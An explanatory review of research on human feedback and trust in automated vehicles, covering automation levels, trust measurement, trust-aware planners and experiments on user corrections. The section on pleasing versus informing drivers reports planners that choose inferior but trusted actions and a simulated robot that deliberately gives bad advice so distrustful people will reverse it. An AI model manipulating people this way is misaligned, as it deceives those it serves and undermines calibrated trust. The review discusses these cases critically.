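# Human Feedback and Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Decisions

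## Human feedback, trust and trustworthiness in automated driving

Human feedback in automated driving is any input from a person that can influence a vehicle's decisions. Drivers give feedback when they take the wheel or correct a manoeuvre the car has planned, and remote workers give it when they answer a query from a driverless taxi. Drivers also give it, often unintentionally, when a company trains its software on their interventions. Feedback may improve the vehicle's driving and may also change how much people trust the vehicle, but either effect can occur without the other.

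Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, used a prototype at Honda's European research institute to work through a case in which a self-driving car on a motorway has a slow truck ahead in the merging lane to its right. The software lists the ways the scene may develop and gives each a probability. For each of the most likely, it computes a path that balances distance to other vehicles, the desired speed and a smooth ride. It then chooses a path based on both its probability and how well it balances these aims. The software's models of lane changes mostly describe overtaking, where a fast vehicle closes on a slow one and has a gap beside it. The truck does not fit this pattern, so the software gives a high probability to the truck going straight on, and the car holds its speed. A driver who saw the truck come off the entrance ramp, and who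 can see its lane running out, expects it to merge. If the driver is right and does nothing, the car will have to brake hard once the truck is in front.

In the prototype, the driver looks at the truck and presses a button. The software then sets the probability that the truck will change lanes to 1.0 and changes nothing else. The planner reruns with this value, and the car slows gently to open a gap. The driver's prediction stays in effect until the truck has merged or is no longer relevant.

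### Where a person can step in

Pressing that button is only one thing the driver could do. *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same idea, sorts cooperation between driver and car into four levels that follow the order in which the software works.

- Perception: the person helps establish what is there. In a concept called ORIAS the driver names aloud an object that the software has failed to recognise, which might be a plastic bag lying in the lane.
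- Prediction: the person supplies what another road user is about to do, as with the truck.
- Plan: the person chooses a manoeuvre or a path, for instance a move to the left lane, and the car carries it out.
- Execution (the 2021 paper calls it "control"): person and automation share the steering or the pedals, so that a driver can press against the wheel to keep a little further from the truck.

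A takeover goes further than any of these, since the whole driving task passes to the person.

The level matters because it determines how much the person has to get right. A driver who orders a lane change must first check that the left lane is free, whereas a driver who only marks the truck can leave that check to the car. Wang and colleagues conclude from this in the 2021 paper that prediction-level input cannot compromise safety. That seems too strong, because a car that slows for a truck which never merges has still slowed on a motorway, possibly with someone close behind. The same paper points out that with plan-level input, the available manoeuvres may not match the driver's reason for intervening. An order to change lanes carries no information about the truck. Perception-level help is difficult at speed because there is little time to name anything, and ORIAS also requires software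 that can detect when it has failed to recognise an object.

This feedback affects only the present drive. Once the truck has merged, the Honda prototype discards the driver's prediction, and at the next entrance ramp the software will make the same forecast as before. Feedback can also change how cars behave on later drives. A company can record when a driver braked or steered, treat that action as an example of what the car should have done, and use many such examples to retrain the policy, the learned rule that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does. One press of the brake may both correct the car immediately and become a training example. A mistaken correction in the present drive affects one car for a few seconds, while one in the training data can spread to every car that receives the new software. The training data can also be ambiguous, because it may show only that somebody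 braked and not that the driver was reacting to the truck.

### Who watches, who takes over and who may be absent

The feedback a person can give depends first on the role the vehicle's design assigns them. The usual vocabulary comes from standard J3016 of the engineering body SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), three of which matter most here.

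At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever safety requires it, with or without a warning. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) stresses that any safety benefit therefore depends on the driver continuing to monitor. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road. The driver may watch a video but must stay in the seat and resume driving on request. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) adds that the Level 3 driver must also notice certain failures of the vehicle itself, which is hard to reconcile with permission to look away. At Level 4, driverless operation, the vehicle drives itself within set limits of place and conditions, and no one aboard has to take over. The driver's seat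 may be empty, and the vehicle may have no steering wheel. Level 5 would remove the limits on place and conditions.

When the truck merges, the human's role depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver who sees that the car is not slowing has a duty to brake. A Level 3 driver may be watching a film and contribute nothing. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi may have no controls, and any human input comes from outside the vehicle. The 2021 revision of J3016 added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" to cover such input, and an SAE (2021) interview about the revision lists this addition among its more important changes. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice without driving it. That person can also be wrong, as an incident with a school bus in Austin, Texas, showed.

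In the SAE standard, a level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 after the driver switches the automation off. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does, so how people behave in that role has to be observed. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

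### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the vehicle's actions under uncertainty. Most research on trust in driving builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Earlier writers had described trust as a belief, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See separate these using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

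Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, includes leaving the automation on, watching it less and not intervening. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since someone may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is not worth the effort. Trustworthiness is how well the vehicle actually performs, including how it handles its own limits. A driver's feelings about the car do not change its performance, but what the driver does about the truck can change it at that moment, so feedback bears on both trust and trustworthiness.

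People base their trust in automation on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver who has passed fifty entrance ramps without trouble has information about performance, but it may mislead if no truck was merging at any of them. Wang and colleagues disclose in the 2022 paper that the Honda software ignores merge signs and map data. This is information about process, and it would warn the driver before the first bad experience.

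Trust is calibrated when it matches the vehicle's ability in the current situation. Overtrust exceeds that ability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead people to leave useful automation switched off. Both can arise with the same car. Suppose the Honda software reliably predicts when a fast car will pull out from behind a slow truck, the pattern its models describe, but regularly misses trucks at the end of an entrance ramp. One driver, after weeks of well-timed lane changes, overtrusts the software and glances at a phone while passing ramps. Another, who once felt the car brake hard behind a merging truck, distrusts it and takes the wheel whenever any vehicle on the right closes on another, often reacting later than the software would have. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) similarly describes distrust as a driver keeping control although the automation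 could do the job better.

Each driver has used experience of one situation to judge another. Lee and See would call their trust low in specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between the things a system does, such as keeping its lane and foreseeing a merge, and temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's ability, as when heavy rain sets in. They also describe resolution, which is high when large differences in ability produce large differences in trust. Because experience of one situation can be a poor guide to another, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, propose measuring a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than kilometres driven. They cite a road study of adaptive cruise control in which limitations that drivers had read about but never encountered disappeared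 from their mental models of the system.

Walker and colleagues also argue that overtrust is the more serious problem when a person must supervise the vehicle, while at Levels 4 and 5 people are more likely to decline to use a vehicle that drives well. This holds for passengers, who have nothing to supervise, but it does not clearly hold for remote assistants, because the vehicle may act on their answers and they can misjudge what it is able to work out for itself.

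Feedback here means information that the person gives the vehicle, although much of the trust literature uses the word for information that the machine gives the person. The vehicle's displays and explanations still matter because they shape what the person does next. The screen in the 2021 prototype shows the vehicles the car has detected and its planned path, with a red arrow beside any vehicle that the software predicts will change lanes. In one test drive, the arrow and the plan showed that the car had already predicted a lane change, so the driver did not intervene. At an entrance ramp with a van, no arrow appeared, and the driver marked the van. Feedback is useful for only a few seconds, however, and the driver sometimes marked a vehicle that the software had already dealt with.

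### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies thirty measures in use, from questionnaires to brain recordings. Many of them capture something related to trust rather than trust itself.

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers in a simulator "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" and had them answer aloud from 1 to 7, eight times in each drive of about fifteen minutes. Asking repeatedly shows how trust changes from one event to the next, which a long form at the end cannot do. However, the ratings have low precision, and researchers cannot tell from them why a driver chose a particular number.

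Questionnaires measure several components of trust at once. A widely used one by Moritz Körber has 19 items, covering matters such as the system's reliability, how understandable it is and what its developers intended. Researchers usually have to interrupt the task to administer a questionnaire, or wait until the end and rely on participants' memory. The most popular questionnaire in the field, a 12-item checklist, tends to draw favourable answers. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often write their own scales, which makes results hard to compare. Wording also affects what a question measures. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people watched videos of a car explaining its driving, then answered how comfortable they would feel relying on it in that situation and whether they would prefer to take control. The first question comes close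 to measuring trust, while the second is closer to a measure of intention. The car's explanations contained different kinds of errors but it drove equally well throughout, so the design can reveal changes in trust that don't stem from changes in driving performance.

Researchers can use gaze to measure trust without interrupting the drive. A driver who trusts the car should look at the road less. Walker and colleagues cite work by Sebastian Hergeth and others that found a strong relation between reported trust and how often drivers checked the road, but Ebinger and colleagues note that other studies found none. Part of the difficulty is that where drivers look also depends on things other than trust. In the experiments by Nkusi and colleagues, the simulated car sounded an alarm when a driver looked away for more than five seconds, so the time drivers spent watching the road partly reflected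 the alarm.

Takeovers are easy to count but harder to interpret than they seem, because a driver may step in out of distrust or to help a car that he or she trusts well enough. When fifteen drivers tried the later Honda prototype, their input improved the car's spacing in traffic while their reported trust showed no significant change.

A driver's failure to intervene is even harder to interpret. The driver who does nothing about the merging truck may trust the car, or may not have seen the truck. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people leave automation running because they have no attention to spare. They also describe an older finding that operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a nervous driver who has little trust in the car, and even less in their own driving, will tend to leave it on. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in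 automation* notes that people can make the same decision to rely on a system whether or not they think highly of it. Nkusi and colleagues told participants to keep the automation on as far as possible and to switch it off only if they felt uneasy or unsafe, so some of the reliance in such a study is compliance with the experimenter.

Calibration is harder to measure than trust because it compares trust with what the vehicle can do. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 and a success rate of nineteen merges in twenty have no common scale. Walker and colleagues accept this and favour judging the balance between trust and capability over measuring it objectively. In practice, an experimenter can make the car perform worse and see whether trust falls. A fall shows that drivers noticed the change, but not whether they trusted the car too much before it or too little afterwards.

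## Models of how trust changes and how a vehicle can plan for it

Drivers' trust in a car depends on what they have seen it do, and that trust affects what they see it do next. The merging truck is an example of this loop.

1. The truck merges, the car slows in good time or brakes late, and the driver notices.
2. The driver's trust rises or falls.
3. At the next entrance ramp the driver relies on the car more or less than before, by leaving the automation on or by taking the wheel.
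4. If the automation stays on, the driver sees how the car copes, and the loop starts again with new evidence. If the driver takes the wheel, there is no new evidence about the car.

Low trust can therefore outlast its cause. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software so that it predicts merging trucks reliably. A driver who leaves the automation on will find this out within a few ramps, but one who takes the wheel before every ramp will go on guarding against a fault that no longer exists. A driver who trusts the automation too much gets contrary evidence sooner, because the automation is on when it fails. But that evidence may be a crash, and a driver who has stopped watching may not notice the near misses that come before it.

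*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) sets trust equal to α / (α + β), where α represents a person's good experiences of a machine and β the bad ones. In its simulations, each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. A driver with α = 50 and β = 100 has a trust of 0.33. Five successes raise it to 0.5 if the driver sees them, but it stays at 0.33 if the driver was steering each time. From a trust of 0.67 (α = 100, β = 50), it takes four successes to restore trust after one failure. Guo and colleagues chose these weights for a simulation, so experiments that stage failures are a better guide to how drivers' trust recovers.

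Their simulated robot advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. Even someone who ignores the advice learns whether it was right. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) distinguishes such advice from automation that acts unless someone intervenes, as a self-driving car does. A driver who takes over never learns whether the car would have braked.

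### Planning when trust is hidden

If trust changes what drivers do, trip-planning software can take it into account. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) did this for route choice in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the current and later steps. Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had already applied the framework to a person's trust in a robot.

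In Sheng and colleagues' model, the hidden part is the driver's trust. The planner can observe where the car is and what lies on the next stretch of road (a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane, an oncoming truck in the neighbouring lane, or nothing). At each junction it picks a road, and the driver then decides whether to take over. The planner predicts this decision using a statistical model of how takeovers depend on trust. In the formal model, the evidence about trust is the driver's own rating on a scale of 1 to 7, but takeovers are also evidence because they depend on trust. The reward for each incident is as follows.

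| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car handles it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty road earns 5 points when the car drives itself. Manual driving earns none because Sheng and colleagues wanted drivers to be free to read or use a phone. They also assumed that the car handles every incident safely, which the drivers did not know. Under that assumption, every takeover gives up points and trust can never be too high.

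### Data from videos and a test in a simulator

To model takeovers and trust, Sheng and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first rated their trust in automated vehicles. They then watched a simulated video, shown from the driver's seat, of a car approaching an incident, and chose whether to take over. The next video showed either the automation or a human driver handling the incident, depending on their choice. Participants then rated how predictable and dependable the car was, how much faith they had in it for similar incidents, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of these four ratings became their new trust rating. Each participant completed nine trials, three for each type of incident.

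In the resulting model, the next trust rating equals the current one times a multiplier, plus a constant and some random variation. The multiplier and the constant depend on the incident and on whether the participant took over. Trust tended to rise when participants let the car drive and to stay level or fall when they took over, as expected from the loop. But participants chose when to take over, so those who did may have been people whose trust would not have risen anyway.

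To predict takeovers, the model converts trust into a belief *b*, the driver's estimate of the probability that the car will cope with the incident. It uses *b* to average the rewards in the table, *b* × success + (1 − *b*) × failure, and an S-shaped curve converts the result into the probability that the driver leaves the automation on. For a pedestrian, the odds of a takeover are even when *b* is 0.75, and a less confident driver will probably take over. The model fitted the answers much better than one in which *b* never changes (log-likelihoods of −359 and −447, where closer to zero is better). It does badly on oncoming trucks, where the rewards are 1 and 0. The lowest chance of a takeover it can predict there is 27%, but none of the drivers in the later simulator test took over for a truck.

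The use of videos is a larger weakness. Viewers were in no danger, and for ethical reasons Sheng and colleagues showed no crashes or near-crashes. The data therefore contain no failures, and a planner built on them has no basis for predicting how far trust drops when the car makes a mistake.

The planner next chose a route across a small map, once with the trust model and once with *b* fixed. The two routes had the same incidents in different orders. With *b* fixed, the driver met the pedestrian first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the truck. With the trust model, the truck came first and the pedestrian last.

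Twenty-two people then drove in a motion simulator, eleven on each route. Those on the trust-based route took over less often and earned more reward, as defined in the table (F(1, 20) = 9.14, significant at the 1% level). Their average trust rose as they passed the truck and drove along the empty road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. On the other route, trust dropped sharply at the pedestrian, which came first, and rose slowly afterwards.

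Since the car never failed and a takeover scores zero, a higher score on the same incidents means only that drivers took over less often, not that they judged the car more accurately. Passing an oncoming truck tests whether the car can stay in its lane, which is no evidence that it will stop for a pedestrian. But the planner keeps one trust value for all incidents, so a success with the truck raises its forecast that the driver will leave the automation on at the crossing. In Lee and See's terms, trust that carries over like this has low functional specificity. This carryover did no harm in the simulator because the car always stopped. If the car were good at keeping its lane but poor at detecting pedestrians, the same route would relax drivers just before they most needed to take over.

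A single trust value also combines trust from different sources. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites a division of trust into a baseline from personality, adjustments to the situation, and what a person has learned from experience. Two drivers with the same rating may therefore respond differently to the same incident.

### Revising the estimate after a takeover

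A small example with invented numbers shows how a takeover changes a planner's estimate. Let trust be either high or low, and suppose the planner gives high trust a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that drivers take over at a certain kind of incident with probability 0.1 when their trust is high and 0.5 when it is low. If the driver leaves the automation on, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of high trust:

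(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 0.73

If the driver takes over, it gives:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23

The takeover moves the estimate further than leaving the automation on does, because a takeover is five times as likely under low trust as under high trust, while leaving the automation on is only 1.8 times as likely under high trust as under low. After one takeover, the estimate rises back above 0.6 only after three incidents in a row without another. A full planner would also account for changes in trust between incidents.

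This works only to the extent that takeovers express distrust, and Li et al. object that they also reflect workload and decisions about the task. Suppose that one time in five the driver would take over for such a reason, regardless of trust. The takeover probabilities become 0.28 and 0.6, and a takeover lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.41 instead of 0.23. In Sheng and colleagues' simulator test, an alarm sounded before every incident, which may itself have prompted some takeovers.

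Akash and colleagues' model of partial automation attributes takeovers to low trust alone. It defines "high trust" as the state in which drivers are more likely to rely on the car. In the fitted model, drivers with low trust always take over and drivers with high trust almost never do, so a single takeover is enough to infer low trust. This makes trust in the model hard to distinguish from reliance.

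### Estimating trust from behaviour and from the body

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) model a driver's use of automation as depending on perceived risk and mental workload as well as trust. They had 16 people use conditional automation in a simulator, on a route with several construction zones. At intersections, the participants rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted a separate model to each person. In it, trust one second later equals *a* × present trust + *b* × *d* + *c*, where *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. The modeled driver uses the automation when trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a personal threshold, or workload is above a personal threshold.

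Trust alone accounted for the predicted switches of six drivers, and perceived risk alone for those of three. Three more drivers responded to trust combined with risk or workload, and no threshold affected the predictions for the remaining four. A driver may thus take over because the road looks dangerous, even if their trust has not changed. The models were over 80% accurate in matching when 13 of the 16 drivers used the automation, but this was measured on the same data used to fit them. For the seven drivers with the best fits, Jeevanandam and Jain then used the first half of each drive to predict the second. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them and fell to 41% and 36% for two. The model also leaves out the last step of the loop, since it assumes that trust develops in the same way whether or not the driver is using the automation.

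*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), a follow-up with 20 drivers, estimated a range for each mental state instead of a single value. The estimates combined a second-by-second record of whether the automation was on with occasional ratings by the driver. For eleven drivers, the range matched at least 75% of the later ratings, though a wide range matches more easily. One driver's range matched every rating while covering 38% of all possible values, and another's did so while covering 0.4%.

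The method also predicted whether a driver would be using the automation a minute later. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for a standard probabilistic method. For predictions fifteen seconds ahead, the scores were closer (0.74 and 0.72). Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet used these estimates to control anything in a car. The method still depends on asking drivers questions, which can change how they behave.

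Sensors could let a vehicle estimate trust without asking passengers about it. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded the heart rate, gaze and facial expressions of 31 people during two fully automated drives in a simulator. The participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 seventeen times in all. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the correct rating 94% of the time, compared with about 26% for simple linear models.

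The 94% probably overstates how well the method would work for a new driver. The model used ten-second windows of data that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were nearly identical. Bhalla and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation, but do not mention keeping each person's data on the same side of the split. If near-identical windows fell on both sides, the model could score well by recognising the drive. Most of the labels were also interpolated between ratings, and most ratings were high. The same signals explained at most 17% of the variation in participants' discomfort, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect prediction of trust, because discomfort and trust were strongly correlated (−0.73 in the first drive and −0.97 in the second).

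Facial expressions contributed most to the random forest's predictions and heart rate least. However, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) casts doubt on using facial expressions to infer trust. According to its review of earlier work, heart rate must be observed for longer than skin conductance, so it is poorly suited to brief alarms. One reviewed study found that heart rate rose during risky events but found no relation between heart rate and how large the risk seemed.

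People's expectations also make the signals harder to interpret. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), some participants received information before the drive that made the vehicle seem high-risk. They began more aroused, and when the vehicle made navigation errors, their heart rate and skin conductance changed differently from other participants'. The same heart rate can therefore accompany different levels of trust, so software would have to account for what a driver had heard about the car.

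### Pleasing the driver or informing the driver

Even a perfect estimate of trust doesn't determine how the planner should use it. A planner rewarded whenever people trust the car may learn to please them instead of informing them. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot planner that chooses inferior actions that people trust while trust is low, then switches to better but less trusted actions once trust is high enough. In a milder case, Sheng and colleagues set a route planner to maximise trust on arrival and ignore distance, and it chose a longer route than the shortest one available. Some drivers might welcome the detour, but it doesn't make the car more capable.

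In simulations, Guo and colleagues found that a robot manipulated people when its software modelled those with low trust as doing the opposite of what it recommended. The best plan for a distrusted robot was to give bad advice deliberately, since the person would reverse it, and losing more trust made the reversal more reliable. Trust that started at 0.33 fell to about 0.23. A bonus for gaining trust corrected most of this, but the robot did somewhat worse on the task when trust started low. The manipulation did not arise when the software modelled distrustful people as following their own judgement. The study had no human participants, so it shows only how a planner behaves under a given assumption about people, which may be wrong.

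The bonus still rewards trust itself, so the original objection applies again. Guo and colleagues warn that maximising trust alone can harm performance, citing an experiment by Chen et al. with human participants. A better answer is to reward calibrated trust. In the planner by Akash and colleagues, high trust scores +1 when the car's reliability is high and −1 when it is low. Low trust scores the reverse, and both score 0 when reliability is medium. This gives the planner no reward for raising a driver's trust in an unreliable car.

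A reward for calibrating trust may still leave the driver poorly informed. The planner can influence trust only by showing or hiding coloured boxes that mark cars and pedestrians on the driver's view of the road. In the model, which Akash and colleagues fitted to ten people in a city simulator, the boxes kept trust high even when reliability was low. To lower trust to the right level, the planner would have to hide the boxes, giving the driver less information about the traffic just when the car was performing badly. The reward therefore needs a separate requirement to tell the driver the truth, for instance by warning that the car is performing badly.

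The planner also needs a measure of the car's reliability. Akash and colleagues defined reliability by how far before the stop line the car halted, counting more than 15 metres as high. They acknowledge that this resembles driving style, but it is easy to measure. The Honda software had no such measure at the entrance ramp and assigned high confidence to its forecast, so a planner designed to calibrate trust would have encouraged the driver to trust the car just when the driver should have doubted it.

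Simulations by Guo and colleagues, which assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement, support this point. When the software's sensors were assumed to be more accurate than the person's information, the software favoured high trust. When the person's information was assumed to be more accurate, it favoured low trust, even though it had no special reward for calibration. A planner rewarded for good outcomes can thus favour the right level of trust by itself, provided that its estimate of its own accuracy is correct.

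## Experiments on letting people correct or guide the system

In the models described so far, trust changes with what a person sees the car do. Giving feedback might also change trust directly. A driver who marks the merging truck sees the same traffic as one who only watches, but also has to notice and correct the software's mistake. To test whether correcting matters in itself, researchers can show two groups the same performance and let only one group correct it. The cleanest experiments of this kind use photographs and textbook passages rather than cars.

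### Correcting boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers 90 photographs with boxes around the faces that a computer had supposedly detected. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand and put errors into 18 of the photographs, by missing a face or boxing something else. All participants marked each photograph as right or wrong. About half also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and paused the task for 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the other group only that researchers would receive the answers at the end.

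Every participant saw 18 errors, but the errors were spread differently across the rounds. For some participants, accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third. For others, it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. People who made corrections trusted the system less whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the system seemed to improve afterwards and to lower it otherwise.

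The researchers measured trust by how strongly people agreed with three statements, including that the system performs reliably. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in these ratings (effect size 0.049), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. People who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (effect size 0.035). Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember, since a photograph the system got right needed only a quick confirmation, while one it got wrong took work. They add that people may simply have found the work a nuisance.

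Only the group that made corrections believed that the system was learning, so the two groups differed in two ways. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of making corrections from the effect of that belief. In the first of three experiments, 107 people saw the same kind of photographs, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Two groups only marked the system's answers right or wrong, and two others corrected its boxes. The researchers told one group of each kind that the system was learning. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this experiment extends the earlier one rather than independently repeating it.

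The detailed results of the 2026 experiment are weaker than what Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract, that correcting the boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust did not differ significantly between people who corrected the boxes and people who didn't, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050). The only significant effect was that people who made corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse over the three rounds (effect size 0.037). The 2020 results showed effects on trust and estimated accuracy but none on perceived change.

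These differences are smaller than they look. The F values for estimated accuracy and perceived change were nearly the same, at 3.71 and 3.95, but they fell on either side of the threshold for significance, which is about 3.93 with this many people. If correcting lowered trust by as much as it did in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would detect the drop only about two times in three. The 2026 experiment therefore neither refutes nor confirms the earlier finding on trust.

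Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to their trust in it or their estimates of its accuracy. This was a weak test, because the people who were told this were only partly convinced. They gave an average rating of 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

### Adjusting the words behind a classification

Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that the kind of correction mattered. There is a right answer to whether a photograph contains a face, so a person correcting a box can only be pointing out a mistake. For their second experiment, they chose a task with more room for opinion. A simple classifier predicted whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and displayed the five words that had most influenced its prediction. The researchers gave it believable faults, such as a reversed weight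 for the word "hardware", which made the word count as evidence for history.

The 144 participants, again online workers, each read 45 passages, 80% of which the classifier got right. One group reviewed its output, believing this was quality control. A second group corrected its classifications, and a third also changed the list of words to show which ones they thought mattered. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system was learning, which it was not. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, in estimated accuracy or in how relevant they found the classifier's words. A third experiment, with 94 computer science students and a varied order of passages, gave the same result.

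| | 2020 study | 2026, first experiment | 2026, second and third experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Boxes around faces | Boxes around faces | Words behind a classification |
| People kept in the analysis | 153 | 107 | 144 and 94 |
| Trust among those giving more feedback | Lower (0.049) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Their estimates of accuracy | Lower (0.035) | No significant difference (p = 0.050) | No significant difference |

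People's estimates of the system's accuracy also changed over time, although its true accuracy stayed at 80%. In the 2026 photograph experiment, estimates fell between the first round and the third (effect size 0.022), while in the text experiments they rose (0.166 and 0.045). The rise occurred even among people who gave no feedback, so feedback can't explain it. Honeycutt and colleagues think people who see a system's reasons may gradually adopt them. If so, a car that displays its reasoning might seem to improve even if its driving stays the same.

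Honeycutt and colleagues draw on the contrast between the tasks to propose that correcting an objective error draws attention to a system's failings, while adjusting a matter of opinion feels like bringing the system closer to one's own way of thinking. This would also explain why other studies found that people like systems they can adjust. But Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that no single experiment varied how subjective the feedback was. The tasks also differed in material and length, and only the text classifier gave reasons. Its classifications had right answers too, so the people who reworked the words were dealing with plain errors as well as matters of opinion. And a comparison between two groups of 48, the average size in the second experiment, would miss an effect as large as the one from 2020 about four times in ten.

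### Control over algorithms and a voice in teams

Some of the research this proposal tries to accommodate suggests the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Honeycutt and colleagues also describe a program that recommended scientific papers. Users who could adjust its settings rated the same recommendations as more relevant.

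Willingness to use an algorithm is closer to reliance than to trust. A person may accept a forecast because they can correct it, just as a driver may leave the automation on because they can reach the brake. The same person can therefore use a system more and think less of it. In many studies of adjustable systems, users' adjustments really do improve the system, so researchers can't tell whether users like having control or like the better results. Honeycutt and colleagues avoided this problem by faking the updates.

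In a 1995 study of human teams by Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, members trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input than when the leader ignored it. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found something similar for decision procedures in 1996. These findings suggest that drivers would gain trust in a car that visibly responded to their corrections and lose trust in one that ignored them.

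The 2020 photograph study tested this idea and did not support it. People whose corrections seemed to improve the system believed more strongly that it was using their corrections correctly than people who saw no change, but they did not trust it significantly more. Perhaps people don't give software the credit they give a leader who listens, or perhaps having to correct so many obvious errors outweighed that credit.

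### Flagging hazards in a simulated car

The closest driving experiment is the second Honda study, by Wang and colleagues. It used the same approach as the button prototype, but drivers gave input by looking at a vehicle and tapping the steering wheel twice. The 15 participants drove three sessions of about 12 minutes in a simulator and could give input only in the second session.

The researchers chose motorway scenes that the software found hard to predict, such as merging traffic and a drunk driver swerving between lanes. They measured "time to passing", the time until the car would draw level with a slower vehicle at current speeds. A car 60 metres behind a vehicle that is 10 metres per second slower has a time to passing of 6 seconds. Time to passing increased significantly when drivers could give input, which left more room to brake or change lanes. The average number of times the car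 followed another by less than two seconds fell from 7.0 to 4.8, and the total time spent that close fell by a fifth.

Human feedback improved the car's driving by these measures, but the scenes were selected to leave room for improvement, so the study can't show how much input would help on an ordinary motorway trip. Even without input, the car reacted safely once another vehicle actually changed lanes.

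Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions, overall or on any of the questionnaire's six scales. With only 15 people, this doesn't show that input has no effect on trust. Even if the same 15 people reported exactly the same average trust in two sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.55 standard deviations of the individual changes in each direction. That range includes both a moderate rise and a moderate fall in trust.

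If giving input truly changed trust by half a standard deviation, a comparison with 15 drivers would detect the change less than half the time. Researchers would need about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The driving measures reached significance with the same 15 drivers because those changes were large compared with the differences between people. To show that input makes no practical difference to trust, researchers would have to decide beforehand what size of change is negligible, then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

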